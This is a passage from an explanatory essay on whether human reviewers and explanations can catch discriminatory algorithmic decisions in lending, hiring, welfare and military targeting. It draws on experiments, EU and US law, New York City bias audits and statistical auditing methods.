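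Reviewers' attention is also limited. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job that could be so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. They also describe a way to send people fewer cases: a classifier proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, and a person decides only when the set has more than one answer. For some tasks, limiting people's choice to such a set has improved accuracy. The method might not help with discrimination, though, because a model trained on discriminatory decisions could propose an unfair refusal as the only answer, and then nobody would review it.

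Rarity affects how often an objection is right. If 200 of the 1,000 recommendations were unfair instead of 20, the same reviewer would be right in 64% of objections instead of 12.5%. Rarity also changes where a sensible reviewer would put the criterion. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are unfair, and only mistakes have a cost, the best criterion is:

*c* = (1 / *d*′) × ln [ (1 − *p*) / *p* × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

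When 2% are unfair and both mistakes are equally bad, this gives a criterion of 2.15. A reviewer using it would catch only two of the 20 unfair recommendations and stop one fair one, making 19 mistakes in total. The original reviewer makes 104, and a reviewer who never objected would make 20. The original criterion of 0.38 is reasonable only if letting an unfair recommendation stand is about 25 times as bad as stopping a fair one. Many people would accept that ratio when an unfair recommendation would take away a family's benefits, but a reviewer whose employer mainly measures speed has little reason to act on it.

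People seem to overlook rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who has read several hundred innocuous explanations in a row may similarly miss a problematic one.

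The penalty for objecting mainly affects the reviewer's criterion. If the penalty for a false alarm doubled, for instance because the reviewer had to justify it to an annoyed manager, the best criterion for the original reviewer would rise enough to reduce catches from 14 to 11 and false alarms from 98 to 47. The manager might see the drop in false alarms as an improvement.

Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, found that the stakes do shift people's criterion. Participants learned a rule for awarding pay rises based on three performance scores. They then saw employees' names, portraits and scores alongside a panel's decisions, and flagged the decisions they suspected of bias. They suspected discrimination more readily when the panel had refused a rise than when it had granted one. This difference came mostly from the criterion and only slightly from sensitivity.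 Decisions that fitted a familiar pattern, such as refusing a woman or favouring a man, also shifted the criterion.

A reviewer may therefore be slow to object to an undeserved approval, even if such approvals consistently go to one ethnic group, because nobody in the file has visibly lost anything. Participants in this study also had an exact rule for what each employee deserved. Loan officers and judges rarely have one, so they are probably less sensitive than the participants were.

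Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, include the time and resources an organisation provides among the conditions for effective oversight. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

### Lending and hiring in Italy and Germany

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested professionals with an AI that openly used gender and nationality. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant added up as many short sums as possible in five minutes and decided how much of a 100-point loan to repay after it had grown to 300 points.

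The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The fair models predicted performance from age, education, income and an interview score, and the discriminatory models also used gender and nationality. Then 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Bankers earned more if the person they chose had repaid more, and recruiters earned more if the person had solved more sums. About a third of them worked alone, a third worked with the fair models and a third with the discriminatory ones.

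The AI gave each applicant an overall grade and used LIME to grade each characteristic. A professional with the discriminatory AI might see a plus next to "Male" and a minus next to "Female". The researchers had already told this group that the AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, so these professionals didn't have to discover this themselves. Everyone with an AI saw the grades for each characteristic, so the experiment can't show what difference these explanations made.

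The professionals barely followed either AI. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. The table shows the average result of the applicants they chose and the average they would have got by always following the AI.

| | Lending, points repaid | Hiring, correct sums |
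|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Fair AI, professionals' choices | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI, always followed | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Discriminatory AI, professionals' choices | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Discriminatory AI, always followed | 119.8 | 64.8 |

The professionals did no better than chance. The AI's advantage may be inflated, because the models were trained on the same 528 people they graded. But the discriminatory AI would have earned the professionals more than the fair one, so, as in the Airbnb experiment, the payments gave them a reason to accept the discrimination.

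Although the professionals rarely followed the AI, it still influenced them. Working alone, they tended to favour women. Both the fair AI and the discriminatory AI, which strongly favoured men, reduced this tendency. In their summary, Gaudeul and colleagues describe the discriminatory AI's effect as a new bias against women, but in their detailed analysis the clear reversal is among male professionals. The discriminatory AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. This effect was larger among Italian professionals, who hadn't been biased against Italians when they worked alone.

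The professionals were also biased themselves. Before making any choices, only 17% said gender was irrelevant to them, and only 10% said nationality was. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians preferred Italians. These stated preferences predicted their later choices, and German professionals remained biased against Italians when they used the fair AI. Most of the professionals considered nationality relevant, so they would presumably not have objected to an explanation just because it mentioned nationality.

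Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether a fair AI could help a prejudiced person discriminate. Suppose a woman would score 7 on the job and a man 6, and the employer hires a woman only if she seems at least 2 points better. With accurate advice, the employer sees a 1-point lead and hires the man. Without it, the employer might misjudge their scores as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. If this happened often, professionals' preferences would have influenced their choices more when they had an AI, but the study found no such increase. That is reassuring, although the professionals largely ignored the AI, so they could hardly have used it to discriminate more precisely.

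The two groups also gave their AIs similar ratings for fairness, even though the researchers had told each group which kind it was using. In terms of signal detection, the professionals showed almost no sensitivity to whether the AI discriminated. Their general reluctance to follow the AI probably kept some of the discriminatory AI's bias out of the final decisions, but it also kept out the fair AI's advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, an earlier paper on the experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

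Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that the difficulty of objecting also mattered. They saw their role as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and they complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Such feedback could raise sensitivity, which is hard to improve when people never learn which objections were justified.

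### Soldiers and target recommendations

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, also found reluctance to follow an algorithm, in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system that the military uses for targeting and tested how it affected decisions about strikes. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, although the researchers had reason to expect automation bias. Explanations reduced the aversion and, according to the researchers, led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations.

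Lower aversion is good if the recommendations are sound, but aversion concerns people's willingness to trust an algorithm, not their ability to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommended strikes rest on an impermissible consideration, and that officers start with the sensitivity and criterion of the original reviewer. If explanations raise their criterion to 0.8 without changing their sensitivity, objections fall from 112 to about 54. This halves aversion but raises the number of wrongful strikes that officers approve from six to nine. An experiment testing whether explanations help officers detect bad reasons would have to include strikes recommended for bad reasons and compare how often officers refused them with how often they refused the others.

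The finding also seems to conflict with reports from the war in Gaza. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a passage from the paper about Lavender, an Israeli system that identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. According to reports cited in that passage, many operators came to trust the system so much that they approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The commenter wonders whether soldiers behave differently when researchers are watching. Workload could be another reason, since officers who would question an algorithm in an experiment may not have time to do so in a war. Reviewing 37,000 targets takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and more than 3,000 hours at five minutes each.

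Ethnicity, age or appearance can enter targeting through the training data. The legal magazine JUSTICE explains that a military algorithm usually favours or disfavours a group because that group is overrepresented in the data. If most of the known fighters in the records are young men from a few districts, a model may give higher scores to other young men from those districts. A system that analyses video could respond to a style of dress. An explanation might then list location, movements and phone contacts, all of which an officer would expect for a real fighter. Age is especially hard to judge because it gives some indication of who is fighting but doesn't show what a particular person has done.

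### Dutch benefits officials

Amnesty International reported that nobody told the Dutch officials who checked high-risk childcare benefit claims why a score was high. An official could see who the applicant was, but not that the applicant's nationality had raised the score.

Under those conditions, an official has almost no ability to tell unfair scores from fair ones. An official who dismissed 10% of the flagged cases would, on average, dismiss 10% of those flagged only because nationality raised their scores and 10% of the rest. The official might still notice that a particular family had done nothing wrong, if the file contained receipts that showed it.

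In *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022) use the Dutch algorithm as a case study and distinguish these two kinds of evidence. A *rebutting defeater* is independent information that an output is wrong, such as the receipts. An *undercutting defeater* is information that the system is unreliable in this case, such as its reliance on nationality. They propose designing systems to supply such information, based on the ways each system could go wrong. The Dutch officials could look for rebutting defeaters in the file but had no access to undercutting ones.

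An explanation could have been unusually valuable here because the model used nationality as an input for every applicant, so a single official who noticed and reported this could in principle have exposed the problem for everyone. If there is only a 1% chance that an official reading an explanation that lists nationality will recognise the problem and report it, the chance of at least one report after 300 such cases is 95%. This assumes that the officials' reactions are independent, which is optimistic for people with the same training and employer. Fixing the problem would also have required someone to act on the report, since overriding a single case would have left the model unchanged.

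### Child-welfare screeners in Pittsburgh

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had no explanations either, but they did reduce a racial disparity. They answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. Since 2016, an algorithm has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later be removed from home. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of these decisions. They found that the disparity between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children was 9%, and would have been 20% if the algorithm had decided alone.

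The workers saw the score but not the factors behind it. They also had the caller's account and the family's records. In interviews, they described forming an overall picture of the risk and adjusting for what they believed the algorithm got wrong.

The smaller disparity doesn't by itself show that they overrode the right scores, because random overrides can also narrow a gap, as in the example of the women professors labelled as teachers.

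There is better evidence that the workers could recognise bad scores. For a time, a technical fault caused the county's system to miscalculate some of the scores it displayed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compares how workers responded to correct and incorrect scores. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The fault did not concern race, so the study doesn't show that workers could have recognised a score that was too high because a child was Black. But it shows that professionals can detect some of an algorithm's mistakes without an explanation if they have information about the case that the algorithm lacks. A loan officer whose file contains only the algorithm's inputs has much less information for detecting mistakes.

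## What the law asks of explanations and reviewers

Most of the rules in force in December 2026 require the explanation to go to the applicant, usually after the refusal. A law could instead require the lender to give Nadia's loan officer more information. Both approaches rely on an informed person recognising a bad reason, but the officer could change the decision, while the applicant can only complain about it.

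### Automated decisions in European data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", except when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the decision. Automated decisions generally may not rely on ethnic origin, religion or health, but this restriction does not cover sex, age or nationality.

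Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Scholars long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) cites work on both sides. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have since answered much of the question.

The first, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), came in December 2023. A lender had refused credit to an applicant, who asked the German credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated the applicant's score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could refuse to explain because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't explain because it didn't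 know how the agency had calculated the score.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month contract by a mobile phone operator after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

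Neither ruling requires anyone to show the explanation to a reviewer. Article 22 promises human intervention but doesn't specify what that human must know.

If Nadia's officer really weighs her application, the refusal is no longer "solely" automated, and her claim to an explanation under Article 15 becomes much weaker. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive closes this gap for many consumer loans by entitling applicants to an explanation and a review whenever a credit check involves automated processing. Member states must apply it from 20 November 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a lender could automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

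### The AI Act and its new dates

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and hiring software, so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

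These duties don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the date for credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) gives a person adversely affected by a high-risk system the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output, so Nadia would still have this right even if her officer had thought about the case.

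The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which on paper has applied since 2 August 2026, but probably no one can use it yet. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Under the European Union's amended transition rules, a high-risk system already in use before that date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts every credit model that private lenders use today until they make such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

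### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. When Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976, a Senate committee argued that lenders who knew they had to explain their refusals would be discouraged from discriminating. By that reasoning, the duty could reduce discrimination even if no applicant ever spotted an unlawful reason.

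Under the official commentary to Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must name the principal factors it actually scored, even if an applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The commentary also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 amends provisions on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's notice, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). These provisions do not include the duty to give reasons, but the rule affects what an applicant can do with the reasons she gets.

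*Disparate impact* is the American term for a neutral practice that falls harder on a protected group. The Bureau now holds that the Act doesn't cover it. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), which criticises this change, explains that Regulation B had recognised disparate impact since 1977 as the "effects test". Under the new position, an applicant who learns that her neighbourhood counted against her can no longer cite the regulation to argue that this is unlawful because of its effect on her ethnic group. A lender that chose neighbourhood in order to exclude the group would still be breaking the law, but that intent is much harder to prove.

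The change may not last, because courts may not accept the Bureau's reading, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact remain unchanged, which matters most for mortgages.

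### One refusal under each rule

Nadia's lender doubles her debt and adds 1 point for her neighbourhood. Her score is 3, above the limit of 2. Suppose an officer signs the refusal but almost always follows the score. The table shows what each rule might produce.

| Rule | In force in December 2026 | What Nadia gets | What the officer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes | "With half the debt, you would have been approved" | Nothing |
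| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | A chance to contest the refusal before a person | Nadia's objections |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | Nothing | "Debt +1.0, neighbourhood +0.5", with a way to override |
| AI Act, Article 86 | On paper | "A score was used, based mainly on your debt and neighbourhood" | Nothing |
| Regulation B | Yes | "Debt too high for income; neighbourhood" | Nothing |

Regulation B's commentary allows lenders to find the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average applicant's. Nadia has 2 points for debt against an average of 1, and 1 point for neighbourhood against an average of 0.5. The differences are 1.0 and 0.5, the same as her SHAP values. With only two factors, both would appear in the notice. If the lender used twenty factors and neighbourhood came fifth, a notice with four reasons would probably omit it. The lender's answer under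 Article 15 could also omit neighbourhood if the lender chose a counterfactual about debt.

Even when neighbourhood does appear, no rule in the table requires the lender to add that 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in neighbourhood 1. Nadia may already know this because she lives there, so she could be better placed than the officer to recognise the proxy. But she sees only her own refusal and can't tell whether her neighbours were refused too.

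The developer could find out, because the Omnibus added Article 4a to the AI Act, which lets developers of high-risk systems process data on ethnicity to detect and correct bias if other data wouldn't be enough. They must delete the data afterwards and may not pass it to anyone else. They could still tell the officer what they had found, but the article doesn't require them to.

These rules would do more to prevent the direct use of ethnicity. If the lender scored applicants on ethnicity and it was a principal reason for the refusal, Regulation B would require the lender to admit illegal discrimination in its notice. A lender that foresaw this would probably take ethnicity out of the model, but might leave neighbourhood in.

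### Explanations as evidence of discrimination

Under EU law, discrimination is *direct* if the criterion applied is based on a prohibited ground and *indirect* if the criterion is seemingly neutral. As *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods* sets out, both also require a comparison showing that a protected group received less favourable treatment.

Suppose half of all applicants owe more than half a year's income, and a tenth owe more than a full year's. Nadia's lender then refuses 50% of applicants from neighbourhood 1 and 10% from neighbourhood 0. For the two ethnic groups, the refusal rates are:

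Group B: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Group A: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

Nadia's chart shows her the neutral criterion, neighbourhood, but neither of these percentages. If she had the percentages, she could make a case that would require the lender to justify using neighbourhood, though without the chart she might not know which criterion to challenge.

Vale and colleagues are mainly concerned with the opposite use, in which a company cites explanations that never mention a protected trait as proof that it doesn't discriminate. They argue that post-hoc methods can't prove this, partly because these methods aren't designed to compare outcomes between groups. This seems right, and Nadia's case supports the stronger claim that even perfectly accurate explanations can't prove it. Her lender's explanations could be accurate and never mention ethnicity, even though the refusal rates were 42%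 and 18%.

*Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* offers a more hopeful standard, arguing that a good explanation should show which changes within the applicant's control would have led to approval, and that irrelevant group traits would not have changed the result. The second requirement would improve on a lone sentence about debt, since it would expose any lender that used ethnicity directly. But Nadia's lender would pass, because changing only her ethnicity leaves her score at 3. The lender would truthfully reassure her that her ethnicity did not change the result, even though its model refuses her group more than twice as often.

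### The bait and switch

Lawmakers who require explanations ask for the actual reasons behind a decision. A Canadian bill that lapsed in 2025, for example, would have required "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". Babic and Cohen object to such requirements because a company with an opaque model typically supplies a post-hoc explanation instead. They call this explanation "insincere-by-design" because it comes from a second model that didn't make the decision. They add that several different explanations may fit the same decision, so an applicant can't safely plan around any of them, and that an after-the-fact rationalisation gives nobody grounds for blame.

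This criticism doesn't apply to Nadia's lender, whose formula anyone could read. It is serious for a lender that uses a neural network, since both Regulation B and *Dun & Bradstreet* require an account of what the lender actually did. If the only account comes from a second model, the lender can't be sure that the reasons in its notice are true.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* quotes a blunter version of the objection from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the model. The paper replies that explanations can be useful without reproducing a system's reasoning, for instance by helping clinicians predict what the system will do. Rudin's argument is also limited because a reviewer who wants to know whether ethnicity affected a score needs only a true answer to that question,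 not a copy of the model. Running the model again with a different ethnicity can show whether it used ethnicity directly, and a legal duty to run that test would be easier to enforce than a duty to be sincere.

### Whether a human in the loop protects anyone

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 does. Others go further, such as a Washington State law that requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions based on facial recognition.

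Green argues that most research suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight such policies require. The policies also make oversight look like a safeguard, so governments can feel justified in adopting faulty algorithms and blame a low-level official when something goes wrong. On this view, weak oversight can be worse than none, because an agency might not have risked using the algorithm without it.

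*SCHUFA* resolves a small part of this, because a company can no longer keep a score outside Article 22 just by having someone else sign the decision. The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than Green's summary suggests, given how the child-welfare screeners in Pittsburgh performed, but it gives little reason to think ordinary reviewers will recognise proxies.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of Green's diagnosis in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS considers some common assumptions flawed, including that operators have the authority to override a system and that explanations improve oversight. In Poland, employment advisers were formally allowed to change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but they had heavy workloads and unclear guidelines, and some managers discouraged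 or prohibited changes. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation.

The EDPS nevertheless thinks that organisations can make oversight work. It adopts the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed (the power to intervene, enough information, real agency and fitting intentions) and gives organisations, rather than individual operators, the main responsibility for meeting them. Its recommendations include giving reviewers enough time, protecting them from reprisals, training them on past failures and preferring readable models for high-stakes decisions. It also says that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

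The EDPS also describes a technique from airport security, in which software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and then tells screeners whether they caught the weapons. A lender could do the same by adding invented refusals based on ethnicity or a proxy to an officer's queue. This would keep the officer alert and show the lender what share of these refusals the officer catches, which it otherwise wouldn't know.

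Green would require that kind of evidence before an algorithm is used. A government agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, show that its proposed form of oversight works, and win public approval. The process would be slow, and it would cover only governments, so Nadia's lender would be exempt. The EDPS's advice extends to private companies but isn't binding on them.

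## Finding impermissible influence across many cases

Nadia's reviewer could have a faithful explanation, plenty of time and a wish to be fair, and still not learn that the lender refuses 42% of applicants in group B and 18% in group A, because no single file contains those figures.

A single comparison can raise suspicion. In November 2019 the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, according to The Next Web's *AI models need to be ‘interpretable’ rather than just ‘explainable’* (2020). But spouses can differ in ways other than sex, and one couple can't show how an algorithm treats men and women in general.

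### How many decisions it takes

Suppose a lender approves 60% of one group and 55% of another. To detect a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, an auditor needs roughly this many decisions in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the true rates are equal. The 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance (the *power* of the test) of detecting the gap if it is real. For rates of 60% and 55%, *n* is about 1,530.

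No loan officer could notice this gap from experience. If one applicant in 20 belonged to the group with the lower rate, the auditor would need about 820 decisions from that group and 15,500 from the other to detect it. An officer who handled 1,000 applications a year would take about 16 years to see that many. The gap at Nadia's lender is so large that about 54 decisions in each group would be enough. Paired résumé tests also need fewer cases because the résumés in each pair differ only in the name, but they detect only responses to whatever the tester changed.

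A gap in raw rates may have an acceptable cause, such as a difference in debts between the groups. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, therefore try to measure "unjustified" disparities, in which one group does better than similarly qualified members of another. A disparity can be unjustified in this sense even if nobody intended it and the decision-maker didn't consider group membership.

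The result depends on what the auditor holds constant. If Nadia's auditor compares people from the same neighbourhood, the gap disappears, because the lender refuses 50% of both groups in neighbourhood 1 and 10% of both in neighbourhood 0. Adjusting for a proxy hides the discrimination that works through it, which statisticians call *included-variable bias*. If the auditor instead compares people who owe between half a year's and a full year's income, she finds that the lender refuses 80% of group B and 20% of group A. This second comparison is the right one unless neighbourhood helps predict repayment, in which case the auditor has to estimate how much it helps.

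### The argument that outcomes are enough

The philosopher Maya Krishnan concludes in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people can use an algorithm responsibly without being able to interpret it. Krishnan argues first that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Pedeferri (2021) lists several things the term might require people to understand, including a prediction, the process that produced it and the reasons that justify it, in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*. People who knew the process still wouldn't know the reasons. Krishnan compares this to asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired.

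Krishnan's second point is that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as preventing discrimination, and that treating the lack of interpretability as the problem rules out other solutions in advance. To address discrimination, Krishnan proposes looking for bias in the outcomes and then, as Buijsman reports, reducing it with techniques that work even on models nobody can explain.

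For example, a developer could train a model to minimise its prediction errors plus a penalty that grows with the gap between two groups' approval rates. The model Nadia's lender uses might then give less weight to neighbourhood without anyone noticing that neighbourhood had caused the gap.

Outcome data can reveal things that explanations can't. Anzenberg and colleagues tested language models without giving them anyone's declared race, so the models' explanations couldn't cite it, yet their scores differed by race. GPT-4o gave high scores to men and women at almost equal rates (a ratio of 0.997), so an auditor who checked only sex would have found nothing wrong, but its lowest ratio between racial groups was 0.77. GPT-4.1's lowest ratio was 0.72 by race and 0.60 for combinations of race and sex.

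### What equal outcomes leave open

Krishnan's argument assumes that people know which outcomes ought to be equal. Popoola and Sheppard summarise proofs that several popular measures of fairness can't all be satisfied when groups differ in how often they repay. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants from group A would repay, and 600 of 1,000 from group B. In both groups, a lender approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't.

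| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 76% | 62% |
| Good borrowers refused | 10% | 10% |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 95% | 87% |

This lender approves good borrowers from both groups at the same rate but violates demographic parity. To make the overall approval rates equal, it would have to refuse more good borrowers from group A or approve more bad ones from group B. The auditor can calculate every measure in the table, but someone still has to decide which one matters most.

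Equal outcomes can also hide unequal treatment. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. A lender could likewise approve both groups at the same rate while refusing group A only for high debts and group B only for short employment. People in each group would then be refused loans under a rule that didn't apply to the other group.

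Krishnan's method also involves a delay. By the time 1,530 people from the group with the 55% approval rate have applied, about 77 of them have been refused loans that they would have got at the other group's rate. The statistics don't identify these people, so the method can protect later applicants, but it doesn't help someone who has already been refused show that they were one of the 77.

### New York City's bias audits

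New York City has tried to make employers publish outcome data. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that replaces or substantially assists human judgment in hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software every year for differences by sex and race, post a summary online and notify candidates. The law doesn't require tests for age or disability.

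The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.8. For software that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, whereas federal regulators use 0.8. Selection rates of 60% and 55% give a ratio of 0.92, which would pass the regulators' test even if thousands of decisions showed that the gap was not due to chance.

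For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. Software is covered if, for instance, its score counts for more than any other criterion, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Employers also have a reason not to publish, because a lawsuit based on a damaging audit could cost much more than the maximum fine, which the study puts at $547,500 a year.

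Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always in a breakdown by race or by race and sex together. Each audit contains many ratios, so most audits can have one below 0.8 even if few ratios are that low. For example, if each of 20 ratios independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one.

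The larger problem was the data. The law lets employers pool records, so an employer can rely on an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions. Auditors used test data in 16% of the reports, and some of that data consisted of scores from a random-number generator. The race or sex of some applicants was missing in 83% of the audits.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing information could matter. If *x* applicants are of unknown ethnicity, the selection rate of a group lies between two extremes:

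selected / (applicants + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applicants + *x*)

The lower limit is calculated as if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and failed, and the upper limit as if they all belonged to it and succeeded. For example, if an employer selects 60% of group A and 110 of 200 known applicants from group B, but doesn't know the ethnicity of another 100, the reported ratio is 0.92. Group B's true selection rate could be anywhere from 37% to 70%, and the ratio from 0.61 to 1.17. Under the lower-limit assumption, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues concede that this assumption is extreme. When they assigned the unknown applicants to groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

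DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". City officials had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three quarters of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the responsible department.

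In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to enforce the law more aggressively under a new commissioner, with more staff and a new research and analytics division. But the city's law requires only disclosure, so any remedy for a bad ratio has to come from other laws. Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Trump administration is attacking the federal protection against disparate impact. Burrows regards that protection as one of the few existing tools for holding automated hiring systems to account.

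This record doesn't refute Krishnan, since a complete audit of an employer's own decisions would be far more informative. But it shows how much Krishnan assumes by starting from access to the outcomes.

### Comparing a live case with similar ones

A different kind of test can run while the applicant is still waiting. Baum, Biewer and colleagues, in *Taming the AI Monster*, describe a university where an employee, Unica, oversees software that scores applicants to a PhD programme. The software uses the ranking of an applicant's last university, their grades and a test score. Unica rejects anyone below a threshold unless she suspects that the score is unfair, in which case she decides the case herself. Checking every application by hand would be slow and unreliable, so an automated monitor helps her:

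1. The university specifies how to measure the difference between two applicants, how to measure the difference between two scores, and how far scores may differ for applicants who are a given distance apart.
2. When the software scores an applicant, the monitor invents similar applicants and runs the software on them.
3. It searches for the invented applicants most likely to break the university's rule, instead of trying them at random.
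4. If it finds one, it alerts Unica.

In symbols, the software *P* treats applicant *i* fairly if, for every possible applicant *i*′:

*d*ₒᵤₜ(*P*(*i*), *P*(*i*′)) ≤ *f*(*d*ᵢₙ(*i*, *i*′))

*d*ᵢₙ is the distance between the applicants, *d*ₒᵤₜ is the distance between their scores, and *f* sets the largest permitted difference in scores. An older definition used a constant multiple of *d*ᵢₙ. With *f*, the university can allow a small jump in score between similar applicants and still forbid scores from rising at the same rate over a longer distance. The monitor generates applicants because the pool may not contain a real person whose qualities would expose the unfairness.

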